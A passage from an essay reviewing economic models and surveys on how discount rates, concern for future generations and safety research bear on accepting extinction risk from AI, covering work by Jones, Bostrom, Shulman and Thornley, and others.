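If extinction would be immediate, by contrast, a more patient planner accepts a greater risk when γ is 1. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same amount to welfare, so 30% growth raises welfare about 17 times as fast as 1.75% growth does. The welfare gap between the two futures keeps widening, and a more patient planner gives more weight to later years, when the gap is widest. As ρ approaches zero, the acceptable risk approaches 94%.

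With γ at 1.5, welfare has an upper limit, which people would approach even without AI. Faster growth only gets them close to it sooner, which matters less to a more patient planner. So the acceptable risk falls from 0.28% to 0.08% as ρ falls from 3% to 0.2%. When γ is above 1, Growiec and Prettner's own figures mostly contradict their statement that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk.

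The very low figures at γ = 1.5 also depend on how well off the model assumes people already are. In this model, welfare is zero at a subsistence level of consumption. The printed results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much, which gives them 99.5% of the highest possible welfare. A year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's estimate. Using Jones's figure changes the results a great deal.

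| Pure time preference (ρ) | Certain extinction: earliest date accepted | Immediate extinction: highest chance accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,571 years | 4% |
| 1% | 214 years | 12% |
| 3% | 63 years | 16% |
| 5% | 38 years | 16% |

A higher ρ still makes the planner accept an earlier extinction. But at a ρ of 3%, changing the value of life raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28% to 16%, far more than any change in ρ within the table does. Two planners with the same ρ and the same estimate of the danger could therefore disagree about whether to build the AI.

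Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people should pay to remove the danger if nobody can stop AI development. With γ at 1 and 30% growth, a planner with ρ at 3% would give up 92% of consumption every year to prevent certain extinction a century from now, but one with ρ at 5% would give up only 27%. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the two planners would give up 87% and 81%, respectively. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their calculation gives the value of eliminating the risk, but not how much risk a given amount of spending would remove.

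They think γ is above 1 for most people, but suggest that a value of 1 or less might better describe the decisions of a few political leaders or heads of AI companies who are unusually willing to gamble with humanity's survival. If so, caring more about later generations could make these leaders more willing to take an immediate risk, so taking it would not show that they cared little about the future.

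### When the planner can wait

A choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of adopting AI later, when it is safer. Suppose a technology would raise welfare by 2% for ever but carries a one-time extinction risk of 10%. Each year of safety research lowers the risk by about a tenth. If b is the benefit (0.02) and k is the rate at which the risk falls (0.1), the planner should wait until the risk reaches

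b/((1 + b)(1 + k/ρ))

At a ρ of 3%, the planner waits 31 years and accepts a risk of 0.45%. At 1% the wait is 40 years and the risk 0.18%, and at 0.1% the wait is 62 years and the risk 0.02%. If research could not lower the risk, k would be zero and the cutoff would be about 2% at any ρ, as in the toy case. Discounting matters only when the planner can wait, because a patient planner loses less by postponing the benefits. The forum essay also found that a lower discount rate could justify a longer pause in AI deployment, although its author later reported an error in the code behind the figures.

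If safety research works quickly, almost any planner should wait. Gan models an AI company in a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, delaying development by no more than a year, the risk falls to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity for which the plan works. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. A planner who considered only survival would have to discount future welfare at a rate ρ of about 130% a year to prefer full speed.

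Waiting can also show whether a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that starts out no better than the old one but improves faster. It has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. After a disaster, half of the industries using the technology cannot give it up, and they suffer damage worth between one and five times what they produce with it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the planner adopts the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least harm.

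With ρ at 4% and the old technology improving by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies more caution because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

A lower ρ slows adoption for similar reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman plot only a ρ of 4%, but their formula also gives adoption times for other rates. With the new technology improving by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 61 years at a ρ of 3%, 43 at 4% and 31 at 6%. As ρ falls towards the technology's growth rate, adoption almost stops. The model's planner has no preference for spreading consumption evenly, and the disaster harms production without killing everyone, so the result is better evidence about delaying adoption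 than about risking extinction.

Firms adopt the technology sooner than the planner because they ignore part of the harm to other people. In the paper's illustration, a firm whose technology could do damage worth five times its output counts damage worth only about 2.2 times its output. With ρ at 4%, full adoption then takes about 30 years, almost exactly as long as for a planner with ρ at 6% who counts all the harm. One therefore cannot tell from the date of adoption alone whether people were impatient or indifferent to others. A tax equal to the expected harm that each firm ignores would put adoption back on the planner's schedule without changing anyone's discount rate.

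The industries that could do the most damage to society may adopt the technology first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media companies that profit from AI-generated disinformation while it damages democracy. A uniform tax would not correct this, because it would delay adoption in every industry without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it has proved reasonably safe elsewhere.

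Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, also find a case for restraint that does not depend on impatience. The firm and the regulator in their model discount at the same rate, but the firm may care less about harm to society or gain more from success. Both learn about the danger by waiting and by using the technology more widely, though wider use cannot be undone. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the firm can expand its use of the technology and revising the cap as evidence arrives.

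In these models, a higher ρ can raise the acceptable risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on when the danger and the benefits arrive.

| Danger and benefits | Effect of a higher ρ on the risk accepted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a later date | Raises it | Earliest date accepted: 3,567 years at a ρ of 0.2%, 118 years at 5% |
| Continuing risk | Raises it | Highest hazard accepted: 1 in 625,000 a year at 0.2%, 1 in 6,700 at 5% |
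| Immediate risk, with no growth except from AI | None | One in three at any ρ, with γ at 1 |
| Immediate risk, with limited welfare and an unchanged population | Usually raises it | 3.1% at 0.55%, 7.1% at 2% |
| Immediate risk, with welfare that can grow without limit | Lowers it | 88% at 0.2%, 34% at 5% |
| Immediate risk, with longer lives and a growing population | Lowers it | 91% at 0.55%, 30% at 2% |
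| One-time risk that falls while the planner waits | Raises it | 0.02% at 0.1%, 0.45% at 3% |

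## Calculations that count only people alive today

Counting only people alive today gives later generations no weight, which is more extreme than any ordinary discount rate. Even a planner with ρ at 5% counts someone born next year almost fully. A catastrophe in the next few decades would still kill people who already exist, so they have their own reasons to prevent it. A planner who counts only them may therefore be less reckless than their disregard for later generations suggests.

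### What a selfish generation would pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much people who care only about themselves should spend on making AI safer. In this model, AI arrives whatever people do, and they choose only how much to spend on safety, whereas in his earlier model of AI the planner could refuse the technology.

If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, as in his earlier model, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000), but the payment protects all of the person's remaining years, so it makes sense to spread it out. Over ten or twenty years, it comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year.

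Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity in response, which reduced GDP by nearly 4%. Jones argues that a similar effort could be worthwhile if the risk from AI is at least as large. He accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that people would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%.

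How much people should actually spend depends on what the money buys. In Jones's model, AI threatens extinction once, after T years. If people spend a share s of their income on safety every year until then, the chance of extinction is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

where δ₀ is the chance if they spend nothing, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and ξ is the share of that removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. People should raise s until the consumption they give up is worth as much to them as the extra chance of survival.

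| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

Jones also sets γ at 2 and has people discount their own later years at about 1%. With the baseline values, they should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, or about $13,400 per American per year. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the optimal amount falls to 8.3%. It is 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 7.2% if a year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of the removable part.

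Impatience makes less difference than these assumptions do. Jones does not vary the discount rate, but his equation implies that if people discounted their own future at 5% instead of 1%, and still valued their lives at $10 million, the best spending would fall from 15.8% to about 11%. Spending would reach zero only at a discount rate of about 15%.

Jones then solved the model 10 million times, drawing values at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, zero in 33.1%, and between zero and 1% in only 1.8%. These shares depend on Jones's choice of ranges and on treating every value within a range as equally likely, so they are not estimates of the probability that heavy spending is right.

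The runs with no spending combine a low risk with ineffective safety measures. As an approximation, people should spend nothing when

ξ × T × W < 1

where W is what they would pay to eliminate the whole removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the life that a typical person will have left in ten years is worth about 120 years of consumption today. Removing a 0.5% risk of losing it is therefore worth 0.6 years of GDP, and the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It drops below 1 if money can remove only a tenth of the risk, if a year's GDP would eliminate only a tenth of the removable part, or if the initial risk is 0.1%.

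Even slight concern for later people greatly increases the best level of spending. If the living also care about one future generation as large as their own, that level rises from 15.8% to 29.5% in the baseline, and the share of runs with no spending falls from 33.1% to 15%.

### Doubts about the safety budget

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari questions the comparison with Covid. The pandemic was clearly killing people and the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less obvious what a safety budget would pay for. Lashkari suggests climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP, as another comparison. He also puts US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so Jones's baseline would have the country spend about sixteen times as much on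 AI safety as it was investing in AI.

Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari warns that the wording of questions and the availability of vivid scenarios can distort such answers, and quotes critics who think the survey took the pessimists' point of view. These concerns barely affect the baseline, which assumes a risk of only 1%. They would matter if the true risk were nearer 0.1%, because spending to reduce it could then be pointless.

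More seriously, people may not be able to buy safety separately from AI. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies develop the technology. If a safety rule delays a useful system by two years, people lose two years of its benefits, and Jones's budget leaves out that loss.

Some of Lashkari's other points could justify more spending. People who dislike unknown probabilities might plan for the worst plausible one, and extinction may be a greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive at the time. AI could also cause disasters that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power, and the value of a statistical life cannot measure that harm.

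### An ordinary cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with the method US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

One calculation based on Toby Ord's estimates puts the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people at 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. The world population is below nine billion, so such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. An American's chance of dying in one over the next ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

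They propose a package of measures for the US government, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

For a population of 330 million, that saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley use $7 million per life, the lowest of the Department of Transportation's figures, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the whole benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate that US regulators use, they get

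$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so their share of the benefit is about $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Their benefit would exceed the cost at any discount rate up to about 9.8%.

Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit to Americans is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

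The reduction in risk is the weakest number in the calculation because it rests on judgement rather than measurement. To make 0.1 points plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given current evidence, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one case in a thousand. A reduction of 0.08 points would still be enough to justify the cost to living Americans, but a reduction of 0.01 points would not.

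Concern for future people would justify further spending, especially on measures that do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A government that considered the loss of future generations overwhelmingly bad might build sealed underground colonies, pay researchers to stay out of dangerous fields, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would reject such a policy and that it would reduce existential risk only a little more than a policy that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

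They expect extra spending to bring steeply diminishing returns, partly because precautions overlap. In their illustration, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads widely and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

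Governments could also count what citizens would pay out of concern for later generations. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would pay for extensive refuges. Their claim that this approach would achieve almost as much as an all-out effort is plausible for the cheapest measures, but they do not estimate the total risk that would remain under either policy.

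### When delay has its own death toll

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped found the study of existential risk, also counts only people alive today, but his conclusion sounds very different. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might find treatments for ageing and disease.

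In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If AI goes well, they face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which gives them an average of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With p as the chance that it goes badly, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%. The result depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

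Discounting makes these people more cautious. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without AI, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If people discount their own later years at ρ, the cutoff becomes

1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ)

At a discount rate (ρ) of 3%, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe falls from 97% to 44%, because most of the extra centuries of life are too far off to count for much, while the decades that people stand to lose start immediately.

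Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate k. The best time to launch is

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this is zero or less. The table applies his formulas to an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. The last column assumes that a year of life after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now.

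| Discount rate on own life (ρ) | Highest risk accepted, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait if life becomes twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 61% | 10.4 years | 17% | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 32% | 12.5 years | 13% | 5.7 years |

A higher discount rate, ρ, means a longer wait before launch if AI only lengthens life, but a shorter one if AI also makes life much better, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. If safety improves at 10% a year, the effect reverses once life after AI is about 23% better than life now.

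The best wait also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best wait is about four years at any of these discount rates. If it falls by only 1% a year, people who do not discount should launch at once, because waiting would reduce the risk so little, whereas people with ρ at 3% should wait 29 years. If research does not reduce the risk at all, people who do not discount should launch immediately even at a risk of 95%.

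These waits are probably too short. A constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but only about 0.8% of the world's population does, or 170,000 people a day. Most people who can expect to live another 40 years are unlikely to die in the next ten. With the lower rate and no discounting, the best wait in the table rises from 9.4 years to about 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is somewhere between these two.

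Bostrom's more detailed models allow safety research to speed up once a powerful system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In these models, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Better medicine would justify a longer pause. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry a lower risk of dying first than waiting ten years does today.

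People also differ in how long they should want to wait. The old and the sick have less time left, and people with hard lives have less to lose, so giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch. But present bias could postpone it indefinitely. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

### What the surgery comparison leaves out

Bostrom leaves future generations to later work. He also sets aside the moral status of digital minds, the possibility that people live in a simulation, and several other questions he calls "arcane". He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving research into secret military programmes, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

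One objection starts from Bostrom's footnote saying that p can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The simple formula therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan monstrous. But it would leave about 240 million survivors to carry on civilisation, so anyone who gives even slight weight to Parfit's view of extinction has a reason to think the gamble is worse.

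Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected deaths are equal. He also says the plan would treat the survivors and the dead very unequally. This inequality gives egalitarians a reason to prefer the gamble. The distinction between killing and allowing is less helpful, because launching a system that may kill everyone is also something people do to others.

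Even a small concern for later generations can delay the best launch date considerably. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. People who care only about their own life expectancy, and do not discount, should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy, they could wait about 22 years and halve the risk to 16%.

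In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom also misrepresents what living people want. Many of them care about what happens after their deaths, and Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but his argument covers only relatives who are already alive. He argues that this concern roughly cancels out, since the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want to hurry for their grandparents'.

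Häggström also fears that policymakers will treat the calculations as advice, and accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room to disown them. Bostrom has told other critics that counting only existing people is not the view he would endorse after weighing everything. He defends working out its implications because it may be part of a more complicated moral view. He also thinks governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

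### Buying safety and waiting for it

The three calculations differ mainly in what people give up for safety. In Jones's model and in Shulman and Thornley's, people give up some consumption to lower their risk of death, and nobody has to wait for a cure. In Bostrom's models, greater safety requires delay, and some people die while they wait. Without discounting, a year's delay in the table's example is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least two percentage points.

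A selfish generation could therefore agree with all of them, refusing to delay AI by thirty years but still spending heavily to make it safer in the meantime. Bostrom's hopes for longer lives strengthen the case for that spending, because a 1% risk of death shortens life by an average of 0.4 years for someone with 40 years left and by 14 years for someone who expects 1,400.

The case for spending also weakens the claim that neglect of future generations explains why societies accept so much risk. Shulman and Thornley estimated that less than $100 million a year was being spent at the time on reducing the risk of a global catastrophe from AI. If people should spend far more than that for their own sake, indifference to the unborn cannot fully explain why they do not. Impatience about their own lives is not enough to explain it either, because Jones's baseline still justifies spending about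 11% of GDP when people discount their own future at 5%.

Shulman and Thornley suggest other causes. People find it hard to grasp the size and likelihood of a global catastrophe, and safety is a collective good. Their package would cost about $1,200 per American and give each one benefits worth about $2,000, even on their cautious assumptions. But someone who spends years campaigning for it gets the same benefit as everyone else. Politicians have little to gain either, because few voters know about the risks. The same problem arises between countries, since each would prefer the others to pay.

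This inference depends on safety measures working about as well as the calculations assume. A government that spends little because it believes the money would achieve nothing may be mistaken, but it is not neglecting anyone. The inference is also weaker for precautions that require long delays. Someone aged 70 may lose by waiting twenty years for safer AI, even if the wait would greatly improve humanity's chances of survival. If such people make the decision, indifference to later generations could lead them to launch AI too early, even if they do not discount their own future welfare.

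## Surveys and experiments on how people weigh future lives

Models can show what someone with a given discount rate would do, but researchers use surveys and experiments to estimate the rates people actually have. Some ask people to choose between saving lives now and saving more lives later. Others observe how people make decisions with real money when the consequences fall on a later group. With either method, researchers can mistake other motives for pure time preference. Someone who chooses to save lives today may be impatient, may care little about strangers born later, or may doubt that the later lives will really be saved. In a group, people may also sacrifice less for the later group because they expect everyone else to do the same.

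### Lives now or lives later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991. A typical question asked respondents to choose between two pollution programmes that cost the same, one saving 100 lives now and the other saving 200 lives in 25 years, given that the government could afford only one. A follow-up question changed the number of lives saved later or the length of the delay. Cropper and her co-authors used the answers to estimate how many lives saved later the median respondent considered equal to one life saved now.

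| Delay | Sample | Later lives equal to one life now | Implied yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | United States | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | United States | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | Maryland | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | Washington, D.C. area | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | Maryland | 44 | 3.8% |

No single value of ρ fits these answers. The discounting is steepest over the first five years, but nearly everyone whom a programme could save five years from now is already alive, so indifference to the unborn cannot explain it. Between years 50 and 100, when more and more of the people saved would be unborn today, the weight falls by only about 2.8% a year. (That comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different samples.)

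Respondents also disagreed sharply, which the medians don't show. About half, 47%, would rather save 100 lives today than 7,000 a century from now. Someone who counted only existing people would answer this way, but so would anyone who discounted future lives at more than 4.3% a year. At the other extreme, about 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

Cropper and colleagues asked the people who always chose to save lives today why they did so. Among those who had considered delays of 25 or 50 years, 32% said that one should live day by day, 31% that better technology would save people in the future, and 15% that the future is uncertain. The last two reasons, which account for nearly half of this group, are doubts about whether the later programme would be needed or would work, and are unrelated to ρ. Respondents gave these reasons even though the question had specified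 how many lives the programme would save.

Self-interest seems to have played a smaller part. Only about 7% of the same group said the life saved might be their own or a relative's. In the national survey, 40% of people said they had thought about how the programmes would affect them or their families, but they were no more likely than others to choose the immediate programme. For delays of 25 years or more, people with children under 18 at home had discount rates about 1.5 percentage points higher than others. Cropper and her co-authors suggest that parents want to protect their children during childhood.

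The national survey also offered people a choice between a $10,000 lottery prize now and a larger one later. Over five years, the median person discounted money at 20% a year, not much more than the 16.8% for lives. People who always took the money now also discounted lives more heavily. The survey may therefore have partly measured a general dislike of waiting that applies to both money and strangers' lives.

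In *Valuing future life and future lives*, Frederick (2006) draws the same distinction as Cowen between impatience within a life and impatience between generations. In a study published in 2003, he tested how robust the survey results were by asking 401 people about present and future lives in seven different ways. The discount rates varied widely, and with many of the wordings people showed no preference for the present generation.

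Matching questions produced lower discount rates than choice questions. In a choice question, people pick one of two programmes, whereas in a matching question they state how many lives saved later would be as good as a given number saved now. The rates may have differed because choosing draws attention to the delay, while supplying a number draws attention to the lives. Only some wordings brought uncertainty to mind, which also affected the answers. Cropper's figure of 44 lives therefore depends partly on how she asked the question.

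Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Do people favour policies that protect future generations*, asked a representative sample of nearly 10,000 British adults to choose between policies to save lives or prevent floods. The policies differed in how much they would benefit people's own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. Only a minority chose the policies that did most for their own generation. But kinship gives people more reason to favour their children's and grandchildren's generations than later ones, so the results may not apply to people born in 2300.

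Respondents in all these surveys say how a government should distribute a benefit, and they give up nothing themselves. Someone deciding whether to adopt a dangerous technology would enjoy the benefit and impose the deaths on others. A person might rescue one stranger today instead of 44 in a century, and still refuse to cause 44 deaths in a century for a higher income. So even if people answered honestly, the rates in the table are weak evidence of how they would make that decision.

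### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, based a survey on a thought experiment by Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% killed or from 80% to 100%. Parfit thought the second step was worse.

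Most people disagreed with him. In the British sample, only 23% of those who answered the second question thought the last step was worse. Other participants received altered versions of the story, and the table shows how many in each group thought the last step was worse.

| Version of the story | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
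| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| 80% or 100% of people become infertile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| People die, but survivors would have a very long and much happier future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The samples contained 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 students. All the differences from the first row were statistically significant except the American result for infertility, which narrowly missed the usual threshold.

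Schubert and colleagues conclude that many people do not think about the long-term consequences because they focus on the immediate deaths. Discounting could also produce the answers in the first row. Suppose a catastrophe that kills 80% of people leaves the population at a fifth of its old size for a century before it recovers completely. A planner who counts missing lives as a loss will think the last step worse if ρ is below about 1%, and the first step worse if ρ is higher. But a one-paragraph reminder about the long-term future more than doubled the share of people in Britain who thought the last step was worse, and such a reminder should not change anybody's ρ.

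Inattention of this kind has the same practical effect as a high discount rate, but it would be much easier to correct. But inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because half of the British participants who read the reminder still thought the first step was worse. They may have discounted the future, seen no loss in lives that never begin, or expected the future to be mediocre. The last possibility seems to matter, because telling people that the future would be much happier persuaded many more of them.

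The newest survey, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), asked people how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to deserve to be society's top priority. Among 185 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%, but the median threshold for making it the top priority was 30%. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15% and 40%.

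The form of the question made a large difference here too. When the Americans considered extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". Another 251 Americans ranked it sixth out of eight issues, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

These people do not seem indifferent to extinction risks. The median American in the first sample thought the world spent 2% of its income on reducing them and should spend 11%. Jones's figures for what a purely selfish generation should spend on AI safety alone are similar.

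Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some were first asked how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question first lowered the median threshold they set for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no higher priority over issues such as health care. In another experiment, with 568 people, a short lesson in multiplying probabilities by consequences lowered the median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5% but also left priorities unchanged.

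In the experiments, people's political priorities barely changed when their stated reasons for them did, so someone's priorities are poor evidence of their discount rate. The researchers also did not vary the date of the extinction. A catastrophe within 100 years would kill many people now alive, so a low ranking could reflect doubts about what governments can do just as easily as neglect of later generations. A better test would ask some people about extinction in 30 years and others about extinction in 300 years.

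### What economists and philosophers recommend

Experts may be better than telephone respondents at separating ρ from uncertainty and technical progress. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2014 survey sent to 627 economists who had published on discounting. It asked them to advise an imaginary international organisation on public projects with effects more than a century away, and 185 gave numerical answers.

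The most common recommendation for ρ was zero, and 38% of the economists chose 0.1% or less. But some chose much higher rates, up to 8%, which raised the mean to 1.1%, compared with a median of 0.5%. For r, the discount rate on money, both the median and the most common answer were 2%.

At the median economist's ρ, welfare a century away keeps 61% of its weight, compared with about 2% in the median answer to Cropper's question. The gap overstates the moral disagreement, because her respondents gave a single number that could also reflect their doubts about the future. In the toy case, a planner with the median economist's ρ would accept the technology only if the extinction was at least 786 years away.

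Nesje, Drupp and colleagues later sent the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written about discounting, and reported the results in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. Of the 29 philosophers who replied, only 15 gave any numbers, and some questions received 10 answers.

| Recommendation | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ), median | 0.5% | 0% |
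| Pure time preference (ρ), mean | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Share choosing a ρ of zero | 25% | 64% |
| Discount rate on money (r), median | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Discount rate on money (r), mean | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Would accept an r of 2% | 77% | all but one |

The philosophers' 64% is fewer than ten people, so it is weak evidence about philosophers in general. The two groups differ about ρ but recommend nearly the same r. Half of the philosophers chose an r equal to the interest rate they expected, and in both groups only about a fifth recommended the rate that the Ramsey rule would give with their own numbers. Among the economists, those with a ρ one percentage point higher recommended an r only about a third of a point higher. An expert's r is therefore as poor a guide to their ρ as a market rate would be.

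Even the answers about ρ partly reflect the hazard rate. Nesje and colleagues report that the chance of extinction was the most frequent reason either group gave for a ρ above zero. One economist suggested about 0.2% for catastrophic risk. Another reason was kinship. One philosopher argued that people may, and sometimes must, give more weight to those "nearer and dearer" to them. Nesje and colleagues warn in the published version, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), that the apparent agreement hides important differences over how to bring ethics into climate policy.

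Only 30% of the economists gave numbers, although Drupp and colleagues found no consistent bias when they compared these respondents with economists who answered late. The researchers chose people who had published in leading journals, which may have left out many economists from developing countries. They also asked for advice, so the survey does not show how these economists would weigh later generations if they ran a company or a ministry, or whether anyone in such a position takes their advice.

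### Games with real money

Experiments with money can test whether people will give something up. In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) put people into groups of six and gave each person €40. If a group paid a total of €120 into a climate fund, it earned a further €45 for each member. If it fell short, it would probably lose that reward. Players kept whatever they did not pay in, so each had a reason to let the others pay.

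Some groups would receive the reward the next day and others seven weeks later. For the rest, the experimenters would spend the money on planting oaks, which would absorb carbon and benefit people several decades later. According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, the researchers took the idea from a 1995 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling, who had pointed out that one generation must pay to protect the climate while another will benefit.

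Players were most willing to pay when the reward came the next day and least willing when it was spent on trees. No group in the tree version reached the target. The seven-week delay had a weaker effect.

The seven-week version comes closest to isolating impatience, because the same people receive the same money, only later. But ordinary discounting cannot explain much of its effect, since at 5% a year a seven-week delay reduces the value of €45 by only about 30 cents. If the delay made people noticeably less willing to pay, the more likely reason is present bias or doubt that the researchers would hand over the money.

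The tree version changed several things at once. The benefit came decades later and was spread thinly over a great many strangers. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, also pointed out that the reward was no longer money. A player who cared about future people but doubted that a few oaks would help them had little reason to pay.

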